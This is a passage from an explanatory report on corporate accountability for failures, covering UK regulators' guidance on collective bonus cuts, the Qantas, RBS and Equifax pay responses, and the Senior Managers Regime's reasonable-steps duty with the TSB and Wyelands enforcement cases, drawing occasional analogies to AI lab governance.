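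In the experiments with money, participants were mostly strangers who could not talk to one another and would not meet again, so they could not use peer pressure as a real team might. However, people would not necessarily become more responsible over a longer period. When the experimenters repeated the task, low effort under equal sharing, selfish choices in groups, and delegation to avoid punishment all became more common.

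Experts may recognise a warning sign that students would miss, but they also work with other experts they can rely on. Darley and Latané tried a version in which participants were told that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five participants still reported the seizure in time. Five people are too few to settle whether a researcher would report an odd result if they knew a specialist team was due to test the model the following week.

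Random assignment lets the experiments show whether a change in the rules causes a change in behaviour, which is much harder to establish in a company. The results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size at a frontier lab. None of the experiments with penalties let participants hide a failure from the people who decided the punishment, so the results can't show whether a collective pay cut makes a team less willing to report its own mistakes, which is one of the main dangers of a pay penalty. Researchers could test this by letting groups discover a failure first and then decide whether to disclose it, with some facing a collective penalty and others an individual one.

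## How does cutting a whole bonus pool work in practice?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has given UK banks written guidance on collective cuts since 2015, currently under the reference FG23/6. Most of the practical difficulty is in keeping the cut from disappearing into the rest of the bonus calculation, not in taking the money out of the pool.

### Pool, group and individual

A firm can cut the whole bonus pool, the pay of a group of employees or the pay of one person. The FCA expects firms to balance these three kinds of cut, focusing mainly on individuals. If a bank's traders had rigged a price, taking 10% off everyone's bonus would therefore probably not satisfy the FCA on its own.

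The FCA considers a collective cut likely to be appropriate when failings are widespread, or when the firm uses bonuses to meet all or much of the cost of fines, compensation and regulatory action. A cut for widespread failings penalises the way a group of people worked. A cut to recover costs determines whether staff or shareholders pay them, and a firm can defend it even if only a few people misbehaved, because the fine and the bonuses come out of the same profits.

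The FCA sets no percentage for the cut to a bonus pool. If a failure had a material effect on customers, markets, finances or reputation, the FCA expects a "similarly material" cut as a proportion of the pool. Units where the failure mainly arose should bear more of the cut. The FCA holds the business primarily responsible for meeting standards, and expects cuts for control functions such as risk and compliance to reflect that. By the same reasoning, a lab's product team that ignored a release rule would lose more than the evaluators who failed to notice.

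Firms should also check whether the failure inflated past bonuses, so that nobody profits from it. Cutting this year's pool is a poor way to recover those gains, because some of the people who earned the bonuses will have left or moved to another unit, and new recruits will be sharing the smaller pool. Firms can instead use malus and clawback to reduce or recover the original awards.

The FCA has not changed the wording on any of these points since it first issued the guidance in 2015. It made some amendments to the guidance in October 2025, but *Remuneration Reform* (2025), a joint statement by the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), attributes them to a reorganisation of the rules, not a change of policy. The law firm Lewis Silkin confirms in *FCA and PRA joint policy reform* (2025) that the amended guidance still applies.

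In *Remuneration* (2026), a consultation paper published in July, the FCA proposed to revoke FG23/6 as part of a plan to loosen pay rules for asset managers and investment firms that it alone regulates. Those firms would have to consider malus and clawback but would no longer have to use them. The FCA expects to publish final rules in early 2027. Banks would still have to follow the PRA's pay rules, which the FCA also enforces.

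### Finding out what the pool would have been

A pay committee can't calculate how much a failure cost staff unless it knows how large the bonus pool would otherwise have been. The FCA illustrated the calculation with an invented firm in *The 2016/17 Remuneration Round* (2016), a letter to the directors in charge of pay at large banks and investment firms.

| Bonus pool after each step | 2014 (£m) | 2015 (£m) |
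|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 90 | 100 |
| Adjusting for financial risk | 75 | 80 |
| Adjusting for other risks, such as customer complaints | 65 | 75 |
| Using the committee's discretion | 63 | 80 |
| Deducting penalties for past failures | 63 | 60 |

In 2015 the penalty cut the bonus pool by £20 million, a quarter of the £80 million that staff would otherwise have shared. But the final pool was only £3 million smaller than the previous year's, a fall of less than 5%, so an employee who compared the two years' bonuses would hardly notice the penalty. In a year of poor profits, the same employee might see a much bigger drop and mistake it for a penalty.

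The FCA expects firms to apply the penalty separately, after they have considered everything else, so that no later step can reduce its effect. Keeping it separate also helps to prevent double counting. A large fine lowers profits, and may already have shrunk the pool before the committee considers a penalty. Without a separate line for the penalty, the company could charge staff twice for the same fine, or present an ordinary fall in profits as a punishment.

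Following the steps in order doesn't stop a committee from offsetting a penalty in advance. In the FCA's example, the committee used its discretion to add £5 million just before the penalty. Suppose it had known the penalty was coming and added £25 million instead. The records would still show a £20 million penalty, but the pool would have fallen from £100 million to £80 million, the amount staff would have shared if there had been no failure.

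A firm therefore has to justify the earlier steps as well. Under the FCA's *Senior Management Arrangements, Systems and Controls (Remuneration Codes and Consequential Amendments) Instrument* (2025), a bank should be able to give the regulator details of every adjustment to the pool and explain and quantify any use of discretion. The FCA considers it good practice to start with a calculated figure and then apply judgement. It also thinks a bank's risk managers should check the method and attend the committee's meetings to do so.

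### Dividing the cut and keeping it in place

The FCA gives no formula for weighting a cut towards the units at fault, but a simple one would work. The committee gives each unit a weight, multiplies it by the unit's share of the pool, and divides the cut in proportion to the results. Suppose the £80 million pool covers three units with £20 million, £40 million and £20 million, and the failure arose mainly in the first. With a weight of 3 for that unit and 1 for the others, the weighted shares are 60, 40 and 20. The first unit bears half of the £20 million cut, or £10 million, and the others bear about £6.7 million and £3.3 million. Staff in the first unit lose 50% of their bonuses and everyone else loses about 17%, compared with 25% for all staff under an equal cut.

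If a firm has several incidents in a year, the FCA expects its records to show how much each one cost each employee. Suppose £15 million of the cut was for a data leak and £5 million for a failed computer system, with the same weights for both. Someone in the first unit who was due £100,000 would lose £37,500 for the leak and £12,500 for the system failure. If the leak later proved worse, the committee could revisit only that part of the cut. The FCA expects firms to consider further cuts if they made the first one before knowing an incident's full impact.

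The head of a unit that has lost half its pool has a strong incentive to compensate valued staff through a pay rise, a retention award (a payment for staying) or a generous bonus the next year. The FCA expects firms not to make later adjustments, at pool or individual level, that undermine a cut. This is difficult to enforce because a raise nearly always has another possible explanation. Since October 2025, the PRA has also no longer expected banks to notify it of retention awards beforehand, although they must still disclose them in their yearly returns.

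Finally, the FCA expects the firm to tell staff as a group how large a collective cut is and why it was made, and to write to anyone who receives an individual cut. In draft expectations of November 2024, the PRA asked for a method clear enough for employees to understand, so that it encourages the behaviour the firm wants.

When the FCA reviewed 17 of the largest firms after the 2015 bonus round, a significant minority could not clearly show their in-year and collective cuts. They had less trouble with malus and clawback, probably because those start from an award that is already recorded. With an in-year cut, the employee never sees the original figure.

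### Qantas, RBS and Equifax

On 30 June 2025, the last day of its financial year, the Australian airline Qantas detected a cyberattack. The attack affected about six million customers, according to Information Age's *Qantas trims executive bonuses over data breach*. In Qantas' *Annual Report 2025*, published on 5 September, the board announced that it had cut the year's bonuses for the chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, and the five executives who report to her.

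The bonuses depended on a company scorecard. Qantas had scored 139% of its target, and the board lowered the result to 124%. This cost Hudson A$250,000 and the other five a combined A$550,000, about 11% of the bonuses they would otherwise have received. The board cited the large number of customers affected and the importance of protecting their data, and said the cut reflected the executives' "shared accountability". It reported no finding about what any of the six had done. The heads of the loyalty scheme and of international flights and freight lost money under the same adjustment as the chief executive, whether or not they had any say over the systems that failed.

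The cut was collective, but the group was very small. Qantas gave each of its about 25,000 non-executive employees A$1,000 in shares for the same year under a new scheme. It had also just stopped adjusting executives' bonuses by an individual performance factor, which it considered opaque and inconsistently applied. Its difficulty in judging individuals in ordinary years may help explain why it didn't try after the attack.

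The penalty was mild even for the six, whose bonuses remained well above target. Hudson's total pay rose from A$4.38 million to A$6.31 million, according to Bloomberg's *Qantas CEO, Top Executives Lose $522,000 in Pay for Cyberattack* (2025), and was only about 4% lower than it would have been without the cut. For the following year, the board raised the chief executive's long-term share award from 160% to 180% of base pay, worth about A$330,000 more at Hudson's current pay if the company meets its targets. Qantas attributes the increase to market benchmarking, and at the same time it lowered the maximum annual bonus for the other executives. But the example shows how hard it would be for an outsider to tell whether a board is adjusting pay after an ordinary review or giving back what a penalty took away.

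Qantas had gone further the year before. After a review of executive accountability that covered its unlawful outsourcing of ground handling in 2020, it cut the 2022/23 bonuses of the former chief executive and the executives it held accountable by 33%, or A$4.1 million in total. It also cancelled long-term awards worth A$8.36 million that the former chief executive would have received. The board combined a group cut with a much heavier individual one. The executives' combined loss was less than 6% of what the outsourcing eventually cost Qantas, which was A$90 million in penalties and A$120 million in compensation.

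In 2013, Royal Bank of Scotland used money from its bonus pool to help pay the fines it received over its traders' attempts to manipulate Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The UK government then owned most of the bank, so taxpayers would otherwise have borne much of the cost. That is a strong argument for making bankers pay, but it has little to do with whether the bankers who lost money could have stopped the traders. The size of a fine is also a poor measure of how careful any particular colleague was.

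After its 2017 data breach, Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, added a security measure to its bonus plan that could lower bonuses but never raise them. Staff knew about the measure in advance, and the company could reduce their pay for weak security without waiting for another breach. The Qantas scorecard, by contrast, covered profits, customers, staff, safety and climate but not data security, so the board had to use its discretion after the attack. Qantas does have a rule that lets the board reduce executives' bonuses to zero after a serious aviation incident.

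A measure that can only reduce pay also avoids rewarding people for reporting that security is good. But if the company counts completed security training or patched computers, staff may neglect a vulnerability that the count doesn't cover, which is a common problem when work is measured.

### Speed, proof and a message to everyone

The best argument for a collective cut is that a company can make it quickly. Qantas announced its decision 67 days after it detected the attack, while investigations were still under way and before it paid the bonuses. Reaching findings about six executives, each with a right to respond, would probably have taken longer. By then the company might have had to claw back the money.

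A firm that decides quickly can get the size of the penalty wrong, so the FCA expects firms to reconsider it as the facts emerge. The Qantas board acknowledged that the investigations might have further consequences, but said it was important to deal with the effect on pay that year. A company under pressure to move on may treat the cut as the end of the matter, but it can still investigate individuals afterwards. Under the PRA's draft expectations, the information that reaches the pay committee after a serious failure should include root-cause analysis and accountability reviews, which identify who was responsible.

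A collective cut also needs no proof of personal fault, which matters most for failures like OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which may have had no single culprit. But a committee that doesn't ask who was at fault also doesn't learn which job to change. Staff who hear only that "the company fell short" can't tell whether they should have run another test, asked another team a question or refused to approve a release. If the company has found out what went wrong, it can address this problem by publishing the explanation along with the cut.

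Supporters also say that cutting everyone's pay shows the whole company that the failure was serious, and gives people in different teams a common interest in avoiding another. But as the FCA's example shows, staff may miss that message unless the company states the amount. A good year can also obscure the message, because people are unlikely to infer from a 44% rise in the chief executive's total pay that the board was angry about a cyberattack.

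### Innocent staff, small cuts and resignations

The main objection is that people who did nothing wrong lose money. Weighting the cut toward the unit at fault reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it, because careful people work there too. One reply, in the case of a bank, is that bonuses are a share of profits, no one is owed a fixed amount, and colleagues shared the gains while the misconduct was profitable. The FCA expects contracts to make clear that bonuses are conditional and discretionary. This reply is convincing for rigged interest rates, which may have raised everyone's bonus for years, but much weaker for an accident from which nobody gained.

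A company could exempt people who had warned about the problem, which would also encourage others to speak up. But it would have to establish who had warned whom and whether the warning was serious, which is some of the investigation that a collective cut is supposed to avoid. That would still be less work than dividing the blame among everyone, because people who had given a warning would have a reason to come forward with the evidence.

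A second objection is that the cut may be too small to change anyone's behaviour. In the earlier example of an engineer deciding whether to run a check, a $20,000 cut for everybody gave the engineer only a $400 incentive to run it. The company could make the cut larger, as the FCA's insistence on a material proportion of the pool suggests, but that would take more from innocent people. Changing the size of the cut therefore eases one objection but worsens the other.

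Narrowing the group eases both problems. Qantas could have raised the same A$800,000 by taking A$32 from each of its 25,000 other employees, but that would have been unfair to nearly all of them and too little to affect any of them. Taking it from six executives cost them an average of about A$133,000 each. The executives also had more power to improve security than a baggage handler or a pilot. A narrow cut doesn't send a message to everyone through their own pay, but a cut of A$32 each would have sent little message anyway.

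The third worry is that good staff will leave, and the best may go first because they have the most offers. A cut already made gives them little direct reason to go, since they lose the money whether they stay or not, but they may come to expect more cuts for other people's mistakes. Companies can discourage resignations by making leavers forfeit pay. A Qantas executive who resigns normally loses that year's bonus and any shares still in their two-year deferral period. But a rival can compensate new recruits for what they forfeit, a practice common enough in banking that UK regulators have rules about it. A clear explanation, a cap on the yearly loss and a record of individual penalties for those most at fault would probably reassure careful staff more than the threat of forfeiture would.

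### What companies and regulators measured afterwards

There is very little evidence on whether any of these cuts made people more careful. The FCA found in 2016 that firms had improved since it issued its guidance, investigating failures more broadly and considering more managers and control staff for pay cuts. This suggests that the guidance changed how committees worked, but it does not show that traders took fewer risks or that compliance officers reported more problems. The FCA plans no formal evaluation of its proposed 2026 reforms, partly because it would be difficult to separate the effect of pay rules from that of other regulation.

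There also appears to be no published study of how staff behaved after the cuts at Qantas or Royal Bank of Scotland, or after Equifax introduced its security measure. Whether another breach followed would prove little, because serious failures are rare and all three companies were changing much else at the same time. For instance, Qantas strengthened its security immediately after the attack, so that work could explain any later improvement.

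Everyday behaviour would be easier to measure. Qantas judges flight safety partly by the rate at which staff report problems. A company could compare that rate before and after a collective cut, and have auditors look for problems that nobody had reported. If reports fell while the auditors found as many problems as before, staff were probably hiding mistakes to protect their colleagues' bonuses. If both fell, staff were probably being more careful. Comparing heavily and lightly penalised units would be less reliable, because the unit with the biggest cut is usually the one that has just failed, and its managers will be watching it more closely anyway.

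## How does the UK duty to take reasonable steps single out a senior manager?

Staff who lose money in a collective cut may never learn whose job it was to prevent the failure. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began on 7 March 2016, a bank must record in advance which executive is responsible for each part of its business. If the bank later breaks a rule, the regulators can look up the responsible executive and ask whether he or she took reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

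### Why the UK began to name individuals

The regime grew out of the banking crisis of 2007–08 and the scandals that followed. The government's cash outlay on rescuing banks peaked at £133 billion, yet few senior bankers faced any penalty. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Regulators could rarely get past what the commission called an "accountability firewall", because a committee had made the decision and no single member answered for it. The commission's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, said in UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013) that senior bankers' actions had also damaged the reputations of many junior staff who may have done nothing wrong.

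Under the older system, the regulators approved about 35,000 people at banks and large investment firms, but it was often unclear what the most senior of them were responsible for. According to HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015), the regulators could penalise an approved person for breaking general standards of conduct or for being "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm. The second ground gave executives a reason not to ask how their traders were making so much money, since they were safer not knowing than knowing and doing nothing.

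Under the new regime, regulators approve far fewer people. The Treasury estimated that about 3,100 senior managers at those same firms would need approval. The firms themselves would have to certify another 32,000 staff each year as fit for jobs in which they could do significant harm.

### The statement and the map

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. The firm sends it to the regulators when it applies for the person's approval, and must tell them if the responsibilities change. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how it has divided the work among its senior people. The map makes it easier to spot a task that nobody has, or that two people each think the other has.

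At TSB, a British retail bank, the statement for Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, covered information technology, plans for keeping it running in an emergency, and the design and management of a project to replace the bank's computer systems. TSB's map gave every member of its executive committee a part in the same project and made each of them "ultimately accountable" for that part, even if they had delegated the work. An equivalent map at OpenAI in June 2026 would have had to show which executive was responsible for deciding whether to continue a suspicious test run.

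### The three-part test

Section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows the FCA to take action against a senior manager if three things are true:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at that time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach, or to stop it continuing.

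A parallel section gives the PRA the same power. The test originally covered only banks and similar firms, but Part V of the Act now applies it to senior managers at every authorised financial firm.

The first part of the test requires the firm to have broken a rule. If a bank loses a large amount of money without breaking one, its managers aren't liable under this test, however careless they were.

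The third part applies whether or not the manager knew about the breach, so managers no longer benefit from not knowing. The regulator also doesn't have to prove that the missing steps would have worked. In the earlier example of the open port and the exposed password, either engineer could say that the harm would have happened anyway, but that excuse would not help a head of security who had no system for finding such mistakes. The test also covers letting a breach continue, so a manager who was blameless when it began can become liable by failing to stop it.

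The regulators can also reach much the same result through the conduct rules they write for individuals. One of these rules requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The rule's wording does not require the firm to have committed a breach. The PRA relied on conduct rules in the cases of Abarca and of Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, although it had already acted against their banks.

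### Who has to prove it

The *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* originally put the burden of proof on the manager. If a manager's area had broken the rules, the manager was guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The argument for this is that managers know what they did and can usually find the evidence more easily than an outsider can.

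The Treasury abandoned the reversed burden of proof in October 2015, before it took effect. It was planning to extend the regime, which covered fewer than 1,000 firms, to about 60,000 more, most of them much smaller and simpler than banks, and it thought a reversed burden would be disproportionate for them. Some credit unions already in the regime had volunteers as senior managers. Bankers had also lobbied against the change. A leading recruiter said in City A.M.'s *Treasury's U-turn plugs brain drain fears* that it would "undoubtedly" have put people off joining boards. Venkata (2016) points out in *A change of heart* that the parliamentary commission, the government and both regulators had all supported the reversed burden.

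The size of the new firms was a good reason to exempt them, but it doesn't explain why large banks should benefit too. The Treasury included large banks because it wanted one standard for the whole industry, so that financial groups could not gain by moving business to wherever the rules were weaker. Since 10 May 2016, under the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016*, the regulator has had to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

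The Treasury said that managers would be under the same tough obligation as before. The standard they have to meet is the same, but the burden of proof can decide a case when the records are poor. OpenAI has not said who decided to let its test run continue on 27 June 2026. If nobody at the company wrote it down, a regulator would have to show under the present law that there was no sound procedure for such decisions, whereas a reversed burden would require the executive in charge to show that there was one. Regulators can partly make up for this by penalising bad record-keeping itself, as the PRA did in Hunter's case.

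### What the regulators weigh

The PRA asks whether a manager's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in that position. Linklaters, a law firm, stresses the word "range": a manager doesn't have to have chosen the best course, only a defensible one. In the Abarca and Hunter cases, the PRA considered the following:

- **Risk and complexity.** It expected a chief information officer's care to match the risk of a large, complicated project. A small bank that takes on complex deals needs stronger controls than its size would suggest.
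- **Seniority.** It held Hunter, as chief executive, to a more exacting standard than the bank's other managers.
- **Experience and knowledge.** It took into account that Hunter had recently been chief executive and head of risk at another bank, and had been closely involved in the deals that broke the rules, according to JD Supra (2024).
- **Warnings.** It expected managers to look harder after earlier faults, or after a letter from the regulator.
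- **Attempts to put things right.** It acknowledged that Hunter had brought in specialist lawyers and trained staff once the PRA raised concerns, but decided that this was not enough.

A senior manager who delegates work is still responsible for it. The manager can rely on other people, but has to choose what to check and notice when their answers are incomplete. This standard is stricter than the one punishers applied in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, where they were lenient towards players who delegated.

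It is less clear how the duty applies to shared roles. Abarca and another senior manager split responsibility for TSB's compliance with the outsourcing rules, but Linklaters notes that this did not feature in the PRA's findings against him. According to JD Supra, a failure of systems and controls is unlikely to be one senior manager's responsibility alone. If two managers each failed to take reasonable steps, the three-part test does not require the regulator to choose between them or to divide a fixed penalty.

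A committee's approval does not protect the manager who advised it. TSB's board oversaw the computer project and relied on Abarca's assurance, and the PRA penalised Abarca for the quality of that assurance. Directors who are not senior managers can also be at fault for not asking enough questions. In 2025 the PRA took action against a former non-executive director of Wyelands for failing to make inquiries that he should have made (Bank of England, *PRA takes action against former notified non-executive director of Wyelands Bank plc*).

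### A regulator's fine and an employer's pay cut

If the regulator proves its case, it can fine the manager, restrict what they do, or ban them from the industry. Any pay penalty is a separate decision for the employer. The FCA describes the regime as making people accountable to both their employers and the regulators.

The employer and the regulator can therefore reach different conclusions. A pay committee can cut a bonus for a lapse too small for the regulator to pursue, and separate pay rules set out when banks should look further up the management chain. The committee also has a reason not to wait for the regulator. If the regulator takes five years, as it did with Abarca, bonuses deferred for only four will already have vested, and the bank can no longer use malus to reduce them.

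### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, were to build and run it with the help of 85 subcontractors. Abarca had been chief executive of the main Spanish subsidiary before joining TSB.

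TSB made the switch on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The customers' data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch systems. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them. The technical causes were mostly errors in configuration, capacity and coding, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca.

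Many people were supposed to be checking TSB's migration. Besides the board and the executive committee, TSB had a migration committee, which Abarca chaired, and separate risk and audit teams. Outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. The head of each business area signed a statement that the area was ready. These statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS.

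That paragraph was the last in a series of assurances. On 4 April, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by 5 April, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident about the migration. It said some tests were unfinished but it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth supplier replied on 10 April. Nearly all the confirmations mentioned tasks or tests still outstanding. On 17 April, Abarca stated that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could be relied upon. The board made its decision the next day, with a 972-page memorandum but without SABIS's letter.

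The suppliers had said roughly that they expected to be ready once they had finished their work. By the time this reached the board, it had become a statement that SABIS was ready. Everybody in the chain relied on the person before them, and the warnings about unfinished work dropped out along the way. The PRA described the confirmations as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" instead of statements of fact. Its findings suggest several questions that Abarca should have asked:

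- Had the remaining tests finished, and what were the results?
- Had SABIS examined its suppliers' confirmations critically, or only collected them?
- TSB had already moved some services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each move had run into trouble. Was SABIS still capable of running the whole bank?
- Did TSB know enough about the subcontractors? Its head of risk had told the board in October 2017 that the bank still couldn't understand the full risk from the services SABIS would provide.

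None of these needed unusual foresight. The last tests finished on 17 April, the day Abarca signed, so an updated letter could have reached the board in time. The stakes were unusually high because TSB could not realistically go back to its old systems after the switch. Linklaters thinks the case may also be relevant to managers who rely on their own staff. An AI lab executive might be in a similar position if told that the evaluators are "comfortable" with a model they haven't finished testing.

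The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, and it credited him with helping to postpone the migration from its original date of November 2017. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his income of about £777,000 for the previous tax year. A 30% discount for settling early reduced the fine to £81,620, or 10.5% of that income. The two regulators had already fined TSB more than £48 million.

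The PRA fined one man for his own assurance, on a subject that TSB had given him to manage, and did not conclude that he had caused the whole failure. That is the best answer to the objection that it singled him out for a mistake that a board, several committees and many consultants had also failed to catch. A harder objection is that a manager with a detailed record is easier to penalise than colleagues with vaguer jobs. If managers believe this, they have a reason to keep their own responsibilities vague.

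### Iain Hunter and Wyelands Bank

The PRA's case against Hunter suggests that vagueness is not a safe defence. The case concerned Wyelands, a small bank whose owner also controlled GFG, a group of industrial businesses. Banking rules required the bank to keep its exposure to any group of connected borrowers below 25% of its capital. Between May 2017 and December 2018, the bank made four sets of complicated deals without recognising that the borrowers were connected to GFG, and at least three of those sets broke the limit, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Hunter.

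Hunter was chief executive throughout. He was also head of risk for part of the time, including when the bank made the first two sets of deals, and for part of it he took on the finance chief's job of reporting to the PRA. Until March 2019, nobody at the bank had clear responsibility for working out which borrowers were connected. The PRA treated this gap as Hunter's own breach, because a chief executive should have made sure somebody had the job. It also found that he had failed to pass most of GFG's requests for new business to the board, although the bank's policy required it, and that he had made statements to the PRA without properly checking them.

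| | Carlos Abarca, TSB | Iain Hunter, Wyelands Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Division of responsibility | Many executives and suppliers, with duties written down in detail | Several senior roles held by one person, and a vital task given to nobody |
| Main failing | Accepted and passed on an assurance without testing it | Did not set up controls to match the bank's risks |
| Basis of the fine | 15% of annual income | 25% of annual income, raised by a tenth for deterrence |
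| Outcome | £81,620 after a settlement discount | £118,808, and a promise not to work in UK regulated finance again |
| Time from the end of the breach to the fine | 5 years | 3 years and 7 months |

Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* gives the percentages for Hunter and warns managers against holding several senior roles at once. As both chief executive and head of risk, Hunter was in effect checking his own decisions. His case is the more useful one for a company whose staff don't know who can stop a project. OpenAI began clarifying who had that authority only after the Hugging Face incident. By the PRA's reasoning, not settling this earlier could itself be a failure to take reasonable steps.

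### Evidence that the duty changes behaviour

In the PRA's own evaluation of the regime, published in December 2020, most of the firms surveyed reported that the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But these firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator, and few would have wanted to report no change.

Researchers have looked more closely at a similar regime in Australia, which made named bank executives accountable for specific areas from mid-2018. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews of accountable executives and people who reported to them at 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable under the new rules, which led them to manage risk more actively and carefully.

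Some of the interview findings relate directly to diffusion of responsibility. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports signs of less groupthink in committees, because members were more aware that individuals would have to answer for decisions. Senior managers consulted risk and compliance staff more often, and lingering problems got resolved. People had worried beforehand that the rules would frighten executives, make recruitment harder or discourage cooperation between departments, but the researchers found little evidence of any of these. The most common complaint was about the work of documenting reasonable steps.

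This evidence is better than any for collective cuts, but it has serious limits. The findings depend on what bankers said about themselves and their bosses, and feeling accountable doesn't necessarily reduce failures. The rules also came in during a public inquiry into misconduct and a series of scandals. After Westpac's chief executive and chairman lost their jobs over a money-laundering scandal in 2019, other banks reviewed their own controls. Canestrari-Soh thinks the accountability rules amplified that reaction, but nobody can tell how much of it would have happened without them. Banks that had adopted the rules enthusiastically also improved more than others. No one had yet faced enforcement under the regime when Canestrari-Soh wrote in 2021, and he suggested that its effect might fade along with memories of the scandals.

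### Few cases, slow cases and defensive paperwork

The UK regulators have rarely used their powers against senior managers. Almost eight years after the regime began, Hunter's case was only the third they had successfully concluded against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and only the second about reasonable steps. There appears to be no more recent published count. The later action against the Wyelands non-executive doesn't add to the total, because he was not a senior manager. For comparison, the Treasury's 2015 estimates implied that the extended regime would cover roughly 100,000 senior managers.

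The FCA had 47 open investigations into people in senior manager roles in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, so a shortage of investigations doesn't explain the low number. Both Macfarlanes and Linklaters expected more cases within a year or two of Abarca's. Nine months later, only Hunter's case had added anything on reasonable steps.

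The fines can't deter managers much at this rate. If a manager on Abarca's income believed there was a one-in-ten chance of a fine like his after a major failure, the expected cost of a failure would be about £8,000, or 1% of a year's income. The expected cost beforehand would be lower still, since a major failure might never happen. Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment likewise suggests that penalties do little when detection is unlikely.

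Defenders of the regime reply that managers worry more about other consequences than about a fine. An investigation can last for years, and a public finding can end a career. The statements of responsibilities also let supervisors put difficult questions to the right person long before any enforcement action. Penalties might be rare because managers are behaving well, but they would also be rare if breaches were common and hard to prove, so the number of penalties can't show which explanation is right. The Australian evidence gives the defenders some support, since executives there reported taking more care before anyone had faced enforcement.

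Slow enforcement is more clearly harmful. Managers wait years to learn what "reasonable steps" means in practice, and people under investigation live with uncertainty even if they did nothing wrong. A careful regulator can't reconstruct a project like TSB's in a few weeks, but in five years a company could replace most of the people who needed to learn from it.

The third criticism is that managers protect themselves by producing paperwork. Lawyers encourage this to some extent. Linklaters, for example, advises managers to record the steps they take, including when they challenge colleagues. A note made at the time can protect a careful manager from being judged in hindsight, and writing down a reason sometimes exposes a bad one. But TSB's board had 972 pages and identically worded statements when it needed a short letter with its warnings intact. A company that copied the regime could reduce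 the problem by giving little weight to signatures and asking for evidence of decisions, such as a test the manager postponed or a release the manager refused to approve.

### The reforms of 2026

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) sets out the UK government's plans to halve the regime's administrative burden, following a consultation that received 58 responses. Firms complained that they had to update statements of responsibilities for minor changes such as temporary cover, and that yearly certification had become a formality. Several said the UK's approach to individual accountability deterred candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States.

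The regulators made some changes that needed no new law in April and July 2026. The rest depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May. By 9 July the bill had reached its committee stage there, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The law firm expected it to become law by the end of the year but warned that political changes could delay it. The bill would:

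- let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first
- remove the certification of less senior staff from the statute, leaving the regulators to decide what should replace it
- remove the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities, which the regulators could still impose through their own rules
- end firms' statutory duties to report breaches of the conduct rules and to train staff in them.

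None of these changes alters the three-part test, and managers appointed by notification will have the same duties as the others. The change to statements of responsibilities could matter most, since the PRA's case against Abarca started from the documents that made SABIS his responsibility. Some respondents to the consultation feared that firms would let responsibilities become blurred without a statutory requirement. Whether that happens depends on the regulators' rules, which they planned to consult on in the second half of 2026. It would be sensible for firms to stop sending the regulators every minor update, as long as they keep their own dated records, because an investigator may well need to know who was covering for whom when something went wrong.

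In July 2026, the Mills Review of AI in retail finance found that the accountability model comes under strain as AI systems act more independently, though Simmons & Simmons reports that no respondent wanted to change the model. A manager may clearly be responsible for a system that staff are monitoring, yet struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control over what it did. The review called for more guidance on what counts as reasonable steps in that situation. The existing cases give only partial guidance, because Abarca could have asked SABIS for its test results, whereas a manager can't always get a reliable account of why an AI agent acted as it did.

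## What happens when pay penalties fall on named individuals?

A UK bank's pay committee can cut bonuses without waiting for a regulator to prove a case against a senior manager. It can also penalise people whom the senior managers' duty doesn't cover, such as a trader who broke the rules or a colleague who noticed and said nothing. The regulators expect it to consider everyone from the culprit up to the executives and to weigh each person's part, though until recently banks mostly didn't cut the executives' pay.

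### How UK guidance grades individuals

The FCA tells firms not to limit pay penalties to people who took part in misconduct. Firms should consider everyone whose job included an area where poor work contributed to the harm or failed to prevent it. Besides those directly involved, this includes:

- people who could reasonably have been expected to know about the problem, but did not take adequate steps to report it, escalate it or deal with it promptly
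- people who are indirectly responsible because of their role or seniority, including the senior staff who set the firm's strategy and drive its culture.

An employee who never noticed the problem can therefore lose pay if a competent person in the same job would have noticed it.

When setting each person's cut, the committee considers how culpable, involved or responsible the person was and how serious the failure's impact was. Where both are high, the FCA's starting point is a cut of "up to 100%", so a committee could also start at 60%. The cut can be proportionately smaller where responsibility and impact are lower, but it must still be material and large enough to influence behaviour.

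Suppose a bank trader enters false trades to hide losses, and customers lose money as a result. The FCA gives no percentages for the lower grades, so the cuts in this table are invented.

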